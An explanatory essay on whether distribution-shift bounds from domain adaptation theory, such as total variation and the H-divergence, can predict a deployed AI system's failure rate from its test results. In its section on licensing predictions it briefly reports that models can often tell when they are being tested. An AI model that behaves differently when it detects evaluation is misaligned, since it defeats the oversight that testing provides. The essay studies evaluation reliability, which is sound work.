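# Can distribution-shift bounds predict how a deployed AI system will behave? Total variation, moments and rare inputs

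## The argument from test results to deployed behaviour

A distribution-shift bound is a theorem in machine learning that limits how badly a model can perform on one distribution of inputs, given its performance on another distribution and a measure of the distance between the two. Such theorems come from the study of domain adaptation, where models learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem, because they test a system before release on inputs they chose or collected, and users then supply inputs of their own. A bound that applied to these two sets of inputs would turn a test result into a ceiling on the failure rate in real use.

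### Inputs, losses and averages

The *evaluation distribution*, P, is the distribution of test inputs. The *deployment distribution*, Q, is the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use. Researchers in domain adaptation call P the source and Q the target. For a chat assistant, an input is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's latest message, the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the developer.

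A *loss* is a number that scores how bad the system's behaviour is on one input. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, explain the idea with a classifier that predicts heart disease from a patient's cholesterol level. The simplest loss is 0 when the prediction matches the patient's true condition and 1 when it does not. For an assistant, 0 can stand for an acceptable answer and 1 for a failure, with a person or an automated grader deciding which is which. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may bring a good answer on one occasion and a failure on the next. Write ℓ(x) for the average loss on input x. The *expected error* is then the average of ℓ(x) over a distribution of inputs:

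R(P) = Σ P(x) ℓ(x) in evaluation, and R(Q) = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x) in deployment,

where the sums run over all possible inputs. With a loss of 0 or 1, the expected error is simply the failure rate.

Suppose that an assistant fails on 1 of 10,000 test prompts and will then answer a billion requests. Both numbers are realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If the failure rate in deployment is exactly the rate observed in testing, the assistant will fail about 100,000 times. Most of what follows is about whether the two rates will match.

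### Two ways for deployment to differ

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes between evaluation and deployment, but the expected loss on any given input stays the same. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey on whether a city has too many people. An interviewer who stands in the main square meets mostly residents of the crowded centre and hears "yes" too often. Each resident would give the same answer at home as in the square, so the distortion comes entirely from which residents the interviewer meets.

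The same thing can happen to the assistant. If 1% of the test prompts concern medication, and the assistant fails on 1% of those and on nothing else, its expected error in evaluation is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If 5% of real requests concern medication, the expected error rises to 0.0005, or 500,000 failures in the billion requests, even though the assistant answers every question exactly as well as it did in the test.

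Alternatively, the right judgement of a given input can change, which is called *concept shift*. In Kouw and Loog's medical example, a system learns to predict whether flu patients will recover or develop complications, but by the time it is used, doctors count more conditions as complications. For the assistant, the share of medication questions might stay at 1% while new dosage guidance, issued after the test, makes 3% of the medication answers wrong. The failure rate would then triple to 0.0003. Comparing the test prompts with the real requests would show no difference, because only the correct answers have changed.

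A developer can often collect real requests easily, but must judge each answer to find the failures. Unjudged requests can reveal covariate shift but not concept shift, so most guarantees assume that there is no concept shift. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that unless the relation between inputs and correct labels is assumed to stay the same, its bound needs an extra term that cannot be identified from unlabelled deployment data. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) similarly criticises earlier theory for including concept-shift terms that nobody can estimate.

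### From adapting classifiers to certifying systems

The theory grew out of practical problems. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues studied a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They had labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and wanted the program to work on biomedical abstracts, for which they had plenty of text but no labels. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), a longer treatment, opens with a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then has to work for a new user. In both cases there is hope of success because the task itself stays mostly the same. Users mostly agree about what spam is, and a noun in a newspaper is usually a noun in a medical journal.

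The bounds in this literature share a general form. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard version, in which a model's error on the target domain is at most the sum of its error on the source domain, a distance between the two input distributions, and a term for any difference in how the two domains label the same input. A researcher who wants a classifier to transfer well can therefore look for a representation of the data that keeps the source error low and makes the two domains look alike.

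In Ben-David and colleagues' word-labelling experiment, the two quantities in the bound, training loss and distance, together identified the best of three ways of representing words. The distance was measured by how easily a simple classifier could tell financial from biomedical text, on a scale from 0 to 2. With the original features, the distance was 1.796 and the program mislabelled 25.3% of words in the biomedical text. Randomly compressing the features reduced the distance to 0.223 but destroyed information the program needed, and the error rose to 56.1%. The third method, which described words by how often they occur alongside features common in both kinds of text, kept the training loss low, reached a distance of 0.211 and had the lowest error, 21.6%.

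Ranking representations demands much less of a theorem than certifying a failure rate, as Ben-David and colleagues recognised. In their 2006 paper, they warn that their practical estimate of the distance does not yield a valid upper bound on the target error. In their 2010 paper, they plot an approximation to their bound beside measured errors for classifiers of product reviews. They say that the plotted values are not meant as numerical proxies for the true error, but they claim that the curves have similar shapes.

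Later work mostly used such bounds to develop algorithms. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) observes that very few papers in the field compute the value of the bounds they propose, and that the results serve "only to guide optimization or algorithm development". Its table lists 25 published bounds and records no case in which the original paper evaluated the whole bound. Most of the bounds in the summary table of *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) also contain at least one term that cannot be estimated.

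In a finished AI system the model is fixed, so the theory is no longer used to choose a representation. The developer has a test score and needs the theorem to turn it into a bound on the system's performance for its users.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the inference from test results to deployed behaviour runs as follows.

1. The developer knows the expected error on the evaluation distribution.
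2. The developer knows the distance between the evaluation and deployment distributions, and it is small.
3. A theorem bounds the deployment error by the sum of the evaluation error and the distance.
4. Expected error is the quantity that matters for the decision to deploy.

If all four hold, the system will rarely fail in use, and that is reason enough to release it.

The evaluation error is the easiest part to establish, though a test score only estimates the expected error. One failure in 10,000 independent prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. Over a billion requests, that means between roughly 2,500 and 557,000 failures, even if the inputs do not shift. More testing narrows the range, and the amount needed can be calculated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts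 without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with less than a 5% chance of error. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 in the same way takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. The remaining difficulties are harder, so from here on we will assume that the assistant's true evaluation error is exactly 1 in 10,000.

The distance is harder to know before release, because deployment has not happened yet. Domain adaptation theory normally assumes that some target data is available. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes the same assumption for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It sorts tasks into a fixed, finite set of categories, counts how often each occurs in samples of evaluation and deployment tasks, and uses the difference in frequencies to control the agents' expected reward, provided some further conditions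 hold. For a new product, the nearest substitute for deployment data is traffic from a trial release or from the previous model. Jones and colleagues note that trial data addresses part of the shift, but not changes over time.

The inequality holds whenever its conditions do. The simple form above, evaluation error plus distance, assumes covariate shift, which Breitholtz and Johansson state cannot be verified statistically without labels from the target. A developer with enough judged examples from deployment to check this condition could estimate the deployment error directly and would not need the bound. Ben-David and colleagues described the same problem in 2010 with another term in their theorem, since anyone with enough target data to estimate that term would have no reason to adapt a source classifier.

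Unlike the others, the claim that expected error is what matters can't be settled by measurement. It is a judgement about what the developer should care about, and it becomes doubtful when one failure can do very severe harm, because a single failure in a billion requests changes the average error by only one billionth.

### What it takes to license a prediction

A bound *licenses* a prediction about deployment if the developer can check the bound's premises before deployment and its conclusion is tight enough to base a decision on.

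Breitholtz and Johansson reach nearly the same standard by considering a classifier trained at one hospital and used at another. They want a bound that a hospital can compute from the data it has, and that is close to the error in actual use or at least not vacuous. A *vacuous* bound is true but useless, such as a guarantee that the failure rate will not exceed 100%.

How tight a bound needs to be depends on the decision. A guarantee that the assistant fails on at most 1% of requests is informative, but it still allows ten million failures in a billion requests. That may be tolerable if a failure is a clumsy sentence, but it does not justify release if a failure is a dangerous dose. A developer may also have good grounds to believe a premise that no data can confirm, such as that the standard for a correct answer won't change over the next few months. The prediction then rests on those grounds,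 since the bound only calculates what follows from its premises.

Some certificates meet the standard within a narrow scope. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) offers one for language models that grade the output of other models. It covers one fixed combination of prompt distribution, answering model and sampling settings, so it applies only when Q equals P. If any of the three changes, the user has to recompute the certificate on a labelled sample from the new distribution.

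Kaur sets out three requirements for an evaluation to license conclusions about deployed behaviour. The sample must be large enough to detect the differences that matter, the test inputs must represent the deployment distribution, and passing must be evidence of an underlying safety property rather than of skill at passing tests. Kaur also warns against concluding too much when a test falls short of these requirements. Early drug regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and the thalidomide disaster was one result. Medicine responded by working out how large a trial must be to support a given claim, not by dismissing trials as uninformative.

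If a bound does not support a prediction, that gives no reason to believe the prediction is false. A ceiling of 100% is consistent with a failure rate of 50% and equally with 1 in 10,000. With the word-labelling program's original features, for example, the distance of 1.796 was enough by itself to push the bound past 100%, but the program still labelled about three words in four correctly, which nobody could have predicted from the bound alone.

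A forecast can be useful without a theorem of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start from the view that most pre-release tests give limited evidence about failure rates in use, because they cover too little, they overrepresent difficult prompts, and models can often tell that they are being tested. They instead take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. They report that this method gave informative estimates of the failure rates after release. The case for trusting such estimates rests on how closely they match those later rates, which is a different kind of support from a proof and has to be judged differently.

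## The total variation bound

The simplest bound on deployment error uses the *total variation distance*, or TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs, such as all prompts about medication. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose the assistant's prompts fall into three topics, and within each topic, test prompts and real requests have the same distribution.

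| Topic | Share of test prompts (P) | Share of real requests (Q) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication | 1% | 5% | +4 points |
| Programming | 40% | 41% | +1 point |
| Everything else | 59% | 54% | −5 points |

The probability of the event "the prompt is about medication" differs by 0.04 between the test and deployment. Medication and programming are the two topics more common in deployment, and together they make up 41% of the test and 46% of deployment, a difference of 0.05. No other event gives a larger difference, so TV is 0.05.

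We can also find TV by adding up the sizes of the differences, 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.10, and halving the result. In general,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The sum without the ½ is the *L1 distance*. It counts every shift twice, because both distributions add up to 1, so when some inputs gain probability, others must lose the same amount. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

Another definition of TV is useful in proofs. A *coupling* is a way of drawing a test prompt and a real request as a pair, where each follows its own distribution but the two draws can depend on each other in any way. TV is the smallest probability of a mismatch under any coupling. In the example, the best coupling uses the same prompt on both sides 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, the test prompt comes from "everything else" and the real request is about medication or programming. Mismatches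 can't be rarer, because real requests fall into those two topics five percentage points more often than test prompts do.

Definitions of TV differ by a factor of two between papers. Ben-David and colleagues and Redko and colleagues double the largest difference, so their distance equals the L1 distance and runs from 0 to 2. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, also double it but give the range as 0 to 1. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, use a formula in their text that is twice the one in their table of distances.

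This factor of two can decide whether a bound is useful. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) describes two distributions whose L1 distance is about 1.24. Adding 1.24 to any source error rate gives a vacuous bound, because an error rate can't exceed 1, but adding half of it, 0.62, gives an informative bound if the source error is below 0.38. From here on, TV means the version that runs from 0 to 1.

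### From distance to expected error

Take a loss that lies between 0 and M on every input, and assume covariate shift, so that ℓ(x) is the same in evaluation and deployment. The change in expected error is then

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] ℓ(x).

Let A be the set of inputs that are more probable in deployment than in evaluation. Outside A, the difference Q(x) − P(x) is zero or negative and the loss is never negative, so those terms can only lower the sum. Leaving them out gives

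R(Q) − R(P) ≤ Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] ℓ(x), summed over A only.

Inside A the differences are positive and the loss is at most M. Replacing ℓ(x) by M therefore gives

R(Q) − R(P) ≤ M · [Q(A) − P(A)] = M · TV(P, Q).

The final equality holds because A contains every input that gains probability, so no event gains more. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound on a fall in the error, so the expected error changes by at most M · TV in either direction.

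Coupling gives the same result more quickly. We can pair a prompt from one distribution with a prompt from the other so that the two differ with probability TV. When they differ, their losses differ by at most M.

If the loss is 0 or 1, M is 1 and the failure rate can rise by no more than TV. But a developer who scores a clumsy sentence as 1 and a dangerous dose as 10,000 has to set M to 10,000, and a TV of 0.05 then allows the average loss to rise by up to 500. If the loss has no upper limit, the argument gives no bound.

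### When the same input no longer has the same loss

The derivation relied on ℓ(x) staying the same. Theorem 1 in the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues drops this condition and adds a term to pay for it. Their theorem concerns a classifier that answers 0 or 1. A *labelling function* gives the correct label for each input, or the probability that the label is 1 if labelling is partly random. Write f_P for the labelling function in evaluation and f_Q for the one in deployment. In the notation used here, the theorem is

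R(Q) ≤ R(P) + 2 · TV(P, Q) + min{ E_P|f_P(x) − f_Q(x)|, E_Q|f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| },

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the two distributions of inputs.

The proof changes the labels first, then the inputs. Judging the classifier by the deployment labels on the evaluation inputs can raise its error by at most the average disagreement between the two labelling functions on those inputs. Switching to the deployment inputs then adds the distance term. Reversing the order gives the same result with the disagreement averaged over deployment inputs, and the theorem uses the smaller average. The factor of 2 in front of TV is unnecessary. It arises because the proof adds up the sizes of both the increases and the decreases in probability between the distributions, whereas Siry and colleagues obtain half as much by using the fact that errors are never negative.

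The same steps work for an assistant if we replace the labelling functions with the expected losses ℓ_P(x) and ℓ_Q(x). In the earlier example, new dosage guidance raises the share of wrong medication answers from 1% to 3%. If the mix of topics matches the test and the answers that were wrong before are still wrong, TV is 0 and the extra term is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The bound is 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003, which is exactly the new failure rate.

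For a finished system, a developer can make the extra term zero by keeping the model and its sampling parameters fixed, including in x everything that affects the answer or its correctness, and applying the same grading standard in both settings. The same x then has the same expected loss wherever it occurs. The model's answers can still be random, because ℓ(x) is already an average over them.

Developers rarely record the full input. They may leave out an assistant's memory of earlier conversations, or the results of a web search tool, which change from day to day. *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation* by Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020) gives a formula for the labelling function when part of the input is missing. The function is an average over all the full inputs that share the remaining part, weighted by how common each one is. These averages can differ between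 two settings even if every full input has the same correct label in both, because the weights can differ.

Suppose many users ask an assistant, in the same words, whether they may take ibuprofen with their other tablets, which are listed in the assistant's memory. Suppose also that the assistant gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time if the list includes a blood thinner and never otherwise. If the list includes a blood thinner for 2% of the test copies of this question and 30% of the real ones, the failure rate on the question is 0.2% in testing and 3% in use. Comparing the questions alone would show no difference between test and use.

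Adding the memory to x solves this problem, but it can raise TV. If x contains only the question, TV compares only events that depend on its wording. Adding the memory keeps those events in the comparison and adds many more, so recording more context can never lower TV.

The date is an extreme case. All test inputs come from before the release and all deployment inputs from after it, so if x includes the date, the two distributions don't overlap and TV is 1. To get a useful bound, the developer has to leave the date out. But the correct answers to some questions, such as who the current prime minister is, depend on the date, so the developer also has to either assume that it makes little difference to the loss or add an allowance for the questions where it does.

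Grading errors also bring back the extra term. If an automated grader misjudges one test answer in 1,000, the recorded and true losses can differ by 0.001 on average, which is ten times the failure rate the test is supposed to establish. Using the same grader after release does not help, because the bound then limits the rate of detected failures, which may be lower than the actual failure rate.

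### Why no smaller bound always holds

Zellinger and colleagues show in their Lemma 1 that no proof can replace TV with something smaller. They fix a classifier and consider every possible labelling function, with the same function applying in both settings. The largest gap between the two expected errors is then exactly half the L1 distance, which is TV.

The proof constructs the worst labelling. Suppose the classifier is wrong on every input that is at least as probable in evaluation as in deployment, and right on all the others. The two error rates are then the probabilities of this set of inputs under P and Q, and no other set has a larger difference between its two probabilities. This classifier does worse in evaluation. Exchanging right and wrong gives one that does worse in deployment, which is the case that should worry a developer. For example, an assistant that failed on every medication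 and programming prompt, and on nothing else, would have a failure rate of 41% in evaluation and 46% in deployment.

No developer would release an assistant that failed 41% of its tests, but one with excellent test results can also reach the bound. Suppose an assistant has an evaluation error of 0.0001. In deployment, 5% of requests are in a language that none of the test prompts used, and the assistant fails on all of them. These requests replace prompts that it handled well, so TV is 0.05 and the deployment error is 0.0501, the maximum the bound allows.

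A developer who knows only the evaluation error and TV therefore cannot guarantee anything better, but more information can help. In the table of topics, for example, no kind of prompt is more than five times as common in deployment as in evaluation, so the failure rate can rise at most fivefold. *Multiplicative bounds* use this reasoning. Other bounds assume that a model can make only certain kinds of mistakes, and they add the joint error λ, the smallest sum of evaluation and deployment errors that any single model in a given class can reach.

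### A bound 500 times the measured rate

With an evaluation error of 0.0001 and a TV of 0.05, the bound on the deployment failure rate is

R(Q) ≤ 0.0001 + 0.05 = 0.0501.

This is about 500 times the measured rate. Over a billion requests, it allows 50.1 million failures, compared with 100,000 at the measured rate. In the earlier example of the shift towards medication questions, the actual number was 500,000, about a hundredth of what the bound allows. The lower bound, 0.0001 − 0.05, adds no information because it is below zero, the minimum possible failure rate.

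The bound is loose because it adds the total variation distance to the evaluation error. When the error is low, even a distance of 0.05 can make up most of the bound.

| Evaluation error | TV | Bound on deployment error | Bound divided by evaluation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.0501 | 501 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.050001 | 50,001 |
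| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 |

For a classifier that makes mistakes on a fifth of its inputs, roughly the error rate in the early domain adaptation experiments, an extra 0.05 is a modest correction. For a system that fails on one in 10,000 test inputs, the same 0.05 makes up nearly the whole bound, and making the system a hundred times more reliable lowers the bound only from 0.0501 to 0.050001. To guarantee that the original system's failure rate will no more than double, the developer would need a TV of at most 0.0001, which means that no event's probability can differ by more than 0.0001 between test and deployment.

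The addition comes from replacing ℓ(x) with M. TV measures how much probability has moved but not where. An extra 5% of requests for recipes and an extra 5% of requests about drug interactions give the same distance. Siry and colleagues explain a bound of this kind by splitting the deployment distribution into the part it shares with the source and the part it does not. The source error limits mistakes on the shared part. The source data does not limit mistakes on the rest, so the bound has to allow for the classifier always being wrong there.

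In the table of learning bounds by Redko and colleagues, 18 of the 24 entries add the distance to the source error and three multiply the two.

### Long interactions

So far, each input has been a single prompt. An AI agent may work through a task in a hundred steps, receiving a new input at each one, such as a message, a file or a search result. If success depends on the whole interaction, the relevant distance is between distributions of whole input sequences, and it can be much larger than the distance at any single step.

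Suppose that the steps are independent and that TV between test and deployment is 0.01 at each of them. We can couple the two interactions step by step, so that each pair of inputs matches with probability 0.99. All 100 pairs then match with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Since TV is the smallest mismatch probability that any coupling can achieve, the distance between whole interactions is at most

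1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.10 for 10 steps, 0.39 for 50 and 0.99 for 500. For an agent that failed in 1 of 10,000 test interactions of 100 steps, the bound would guarantee a failure rate of at most 63% in deployment.

These figures are upper limits, and the actual distance depends on what differs. If 1% of real steps return an error message that never appeared in testing, about 63% of real 100-step interactions contain at least one such message. No test interaction does, so the distance reaches the limit. If instead each step returns a yes or a no, and the probability of "yes" is 50% in testing and 51% in deployment, TV per step is again 0.01. But after 100 steps it is only about 0.08, because the average number of yeses shifts by only one, which is small compared with how much the number varies by chance.

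Real steps aren't independent, since users react to what the assistant has just told them. The limit still holds if, after every possible history, the TV between the test and deployment distributions of the next input is at most 0.01. We can then couple the inputs one step at a time for as long as the histories agree. The condition is demanding because it covers histories that are rare or absent in the test. Conversation length can also differ. If no test conversation runs beyond 20 turns and 10% of real ones do, the TV between whole conversations is at least 0.1, whatever they contain.

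A developer can avoid the growth if failures are separate events that each depend only on the current step. The failure rate per step then rises by at most 0.01, however long the interaction is. But many serious agent failures depend on earlier steps. For example, an agent may misread a file at step 3 and act on the mistake at step 90.

### Estimating the distance from samples

These calculations all took TV as known, but a developer has only samples. Kifer and colleagues, who wanted to detect when the source of a data stream has changed, explain why samples are not enough. They cite a result by Batu and colleagues about distributions over n possible values. Any method will probably fail to tell some pairs of distributions apart if the samples contain fewer than roughly n^(2/3) data points, even though the distance between those distributions is at least 1/3 by their definition, or 1/6 by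 the one used here. With infinitely many possible values, as on the real line, no fixed sample size is enough for every pair.

A thought experiment shows why this is difficult. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 different 20-word prompts. We assign each one to group A or group B by tossing a coin. In one world, test prompts and real requests are both drawn evenly from group A, so TV is 0. In another, test prompts come evenly from A and real requests evenly from B, so TV is 1. An analyst who does not know the groups can distinguish the worlds only by finding the same prompt in both samples, which can happen only in the first world. With a million prompts in each sample there are 10^12 pairs to compare, but even in the first world each pair matches with a probability of only about 2 in 10^60, so the analyst will almost certainly find no match in either world. By the n^(2/3) rule, the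 hardest cases would require samples of about 10^40 prompts. With continuous inputs, we can divide the range into arbitrarily fine pieces before tossing the coins, so we can make the two worlds almost impossible to distinguish at any given sample size.

Estimating TV by calculating it between the two samples themselves fails for the same reason. Two samples from one continuous distribution almost surely have no value in common, so the calculation gives 1 even though the true distance is 0.

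Real requests are not scattered at random like this, and similar prompts tend to be about equally common. An analyst who assumes this kind of regularity may be able to estimate TV, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. The impossibility applies when the analyst assumes nothing about the distributions.

Sorting prompts into a few topics and counting them is much easier, and would recover the 0.05 in the example. But it misses any difference within a topic, such as real medication questions that involve more drugs at once than the test questions did. Apart from sampling error, the result can be smaller than the true TV but never larger, so it can't guarantee a ceiling on the failure rate, which requires a number at least as large as the true TV.

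Even a perfect measurement of TV could mislead, because TV counts differences that don't matter in practice. Kifer and colleagues show that two distributions can have a TV of 0.1 even if they differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. Similarly, if 30% of users end their prompts with a space and the test prompts never do, TV is at least 0.3, even if the space has no effect on the answers. Ben-David and colleagues criticize their own Theorem 1 for the same reason. They point out that the distance covers every measurable set of inputs, although only the sets on which the classifiers under study can make mistakes matter.

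## Distances limited to what a class of models can detect

Ben-David and colleagues responded to this problem by comparing P and Q on fewer sets of inputs. They fix a class of classifiers in advance and count only the differences those classifiers can detect. The resulting distance is never larger than TV, and for simple classes it can be estimated from a moderate sample. However, the bound gains a term that nobody can measure without judged examples from deployment.

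### The H-divergence

Suppose the developer puts a filter in front of the assistant. A separate program gives each request a risk score from 1 to 100, and the filter blocks every request scoring above a threshold. The filter makes an error when it blocks a harmless request or lets a dangerous one through. The developer can choose only the threshold, so there is one possible filter for each threshold. Learning theorists call such a set of candidate classifiers a *hypothesis class*, written H.

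Each filter h in H blocks a certain set of requests. The *H-divergence* is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any of these sets:

d_H(P, Q) = 2 · max |P(h blocks x) − Q(h blocks x)|, over all h in H.

The factor of 2 makes this distance range from 0 to 2, so half of it should be compared with total variation. Suppose the scores fall into three bands, and test prompts and real requests have the same distribution of scores within each band.

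| Risk score | Share of test prompts (P) | Share of real requests (Q) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 50% | 60% |
| Middle | 40% | 20% |
| High | 10% | 20% |

A filter that blocks only the high band blocks 10% of test prompts and 20% of real requests. A filter that also blocks the middle band blocks 50% of test prompts and 40% of real requests. No threshold gives a gap larger than 0.10, and the H-divergence is twice the largest gap, or 0.2.

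Differences that no filter responds to don't affect the H-divergence. If the scoring program ignores spaces at the end of a prompt, for example, differences in those spaces have no effect. Other differences have very little effect. Suppose the filters are thresholds, P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is the same except that it skips numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. The probabilities of exceeding any given threshold then differ by less than a billionth.

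Estimation becomes possible too. The *VC dimension* of a class measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For the threshold filters it is 1, because no filter can block the lower-scoring of two requests and let the higher-scoring one through. Ben-David and colleagues show that for a class with VC dimension v and samples of m inputs from each distribution, the true H-divergence exceeds the one between the samples by at most

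4 · √[(v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 test prompts, 10,000 real requests and 95% confidence, the allowance for the threshold filters is about 0.15. TV has no such allowance unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

To compute the H-divergence between two samples, the analyst can label every test prompt 0 and every real request 1, then train a classifier from H to tell them apart. If the samples are the same size, and H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, the divergence is

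2 · (1 − 2e),

where e is the lowest error rate that any classifier in H achieves on this task. If the best classifier does no better than a coin toss, e is 0.5 and the divergence is 0. If it separates the samples perfectly, the divergence is 2. In the example above, the rule "a high score means a real request" is wrong on 10% of test prompts and 80% of real requests, so e is 0.45 and the formula gives 0.2 again. By the same formula, the distance of 1.796 between financial and biomedical text in the word-labelling experiment corresponds to an error of about 5%, and the distance of 0.211 to an error of about 45%.

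The distance between two samples depends on the class of models used to measure it. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with source and target points that are mixed together on a plane. A linear classifier fails to separate them with a straight line, while a nonlinear one separates them fairly well. The samples are therefore close when measured with linear classifiers but far apart when measured with nonlinear ones.

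Analysts can also overestimate e. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most useful classes, so in practice they train one and use its error. If training misses the best classifier, that error is too high and the divergence is too low. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that such approximations give lower bounds on the distance, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound. A developer whose classifier can't tell test prompts from real requests has therefore not shown that the two are alike, and the deployed system may be better at telling them apart.

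### From blocked requests to errors

The H-divergence limits how much the share of blocked requests can change, but the developer wants to limit the share of errors. A filter is wrong on the requests where its verdict differs from the correct one. If another filter in H always gave the correct verdict, these would be the requests on which the two filters disagree. Ben-David and colleagues therefore compare P and Q on the sets of requests where two filters in H disagree.

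HΔH is the collection of these sets. Filters with thresholds of 30 and 70 disagree on scores from 31 to 70, so for threshold filters HΔH consists of ranges of scores. The *HΔH-divergence* is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set in HΔH. In the table, the middle band makes up 40% of test prompts and 20% of real requests, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.4, twice the H-divergence.

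Usually no filter in H matches the correct verdicts everywhere. Let h\* be the filter whose evaluation and deployment errors, R\*(P) and R\*(Q), add up to the joint error λ. Let D(P) and D(Q) be the rates at which the developer's filter h disagrees with h\* in evaluation and deployment. The bound then follows in three steps.

R(Q) ≤ R\*(Q) + D(Q), because when h is wrong, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree.

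D(Q) ≤ D(P) + ½ · d_HΔH(P, Q), by the definition of the HΔH-divergence.

D(P) ≤ R(P) + R\*(P), because when two filters disagree, one of them is wrong.

Putting these together gives

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ½ · d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

This is the best-known bound in domain adaptation, Theorem 2 in the 2010 paper. It does not assume covariate shift, because λ accounts for any change in the correct verdicts. For example, if the correct verdict reverses between the two settings for requests that make up 1% of each distribution, every filter is wrong about each of those requests in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 0.01.

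If the filter's evaluation error is 0.0001 and λ is 0.002, the bound is 0.0001 + 0.20 + 0.002 = 0.2021, about 2,000 times the evaluation error. Restricting the events keeps the irrelevant trailing space from contributing to the distance, but the theorem still adds the distance to the error, as the TV bound does. When the developer estimates the divergence from samples, the theorem also adds an allowance of 4 · √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]. Even for the threshold filters, reducing this allowance to 0.0001 at 95% confidence would take about 90 billion inputs from each distribution.

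We can adapt the argument from classifiers to an assistant that writes free text. Assume for simplicity that each prompt either always or never leads to a failure, so that the prompts that cause failures form a fixed set. We choose a collection of candidate sets, such as "prompts that mention at least k drugs", and let G be the candidate that best matches the true failure set. Under covariate shift, the failure rate can then rise by at most the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any candidate set, plus the probabilities under P and under Q that a prompt belongs to exactly one of G and the true failure set. The sum of those last two probabilities corresponds to λ. To know that this sum is small, the developer has to know roughly which prompts cause the assistant to fail in deployment.

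### Why λ needs labels from deployment

Suppose every test request that scores above 50 is dangerous and every other test request is harmless. A filter with a threshold of 50 makes no errors on the test. Real requests have the same distribution of scores, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.

The same verdicts may hold in deployment, and then λ is 0 and the filter is perfect there too. Alternatively, 2% of real requests may be dangerous ones that users have worded innocently, with scores spread evenly among those of the harmless requests below 50. Lowering the threshold would block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, so 50 remains the best choice and λ is 0.02. The labelled test prompts and the scores of the real requests are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot calculate from these data which value of λ is right.

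The developer could switch to a richer class, with filters that read the whole text. If one of them caught the disguised requests, λ would fall. But richer classifiers can also pick up more differences between test prompts and real requests, which raises the divergence. The allowance for sampling also grows with the VC dimension. Breitholtz and Johansson cite a result that, for a common type of neural network, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the product of the number of parameters, the number of layers and a logarithm. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the sampling allowance in Theorem 2 is by itself above 1 until the developer has about 900 billion inputs from each distribution.

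Breitholtz and Johansson exclude most published bounds from their experiments because the bounds contain λ or a similar term. They note that the assumption that λ is small cannot be tested, and that it does not follow even from covariate shift and overlapping distributions. Finding an upper bound on λ would mean solving a problem equivalent to the original one.

### What no method can do without labels

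Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that there are limits to how far a cleverer method could avoid these quantities. They consider an algorithm that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and examine three assumptions: that the two input distributions are similar, that λ is small, and that covariate shift holds.

They show that covariate shift, which most guarantees assume, does not ensure successful learning if the input distributions may differ, even when λ is small. It is also not enough if λ may be large, even when the input distributions are similar. These results apply to every algorithm that has no labelled target examples. Similar input distributions and a small λ are enough if similarity is measured by the HΔH-divergence, because they make the bound in Theorem 2 small.

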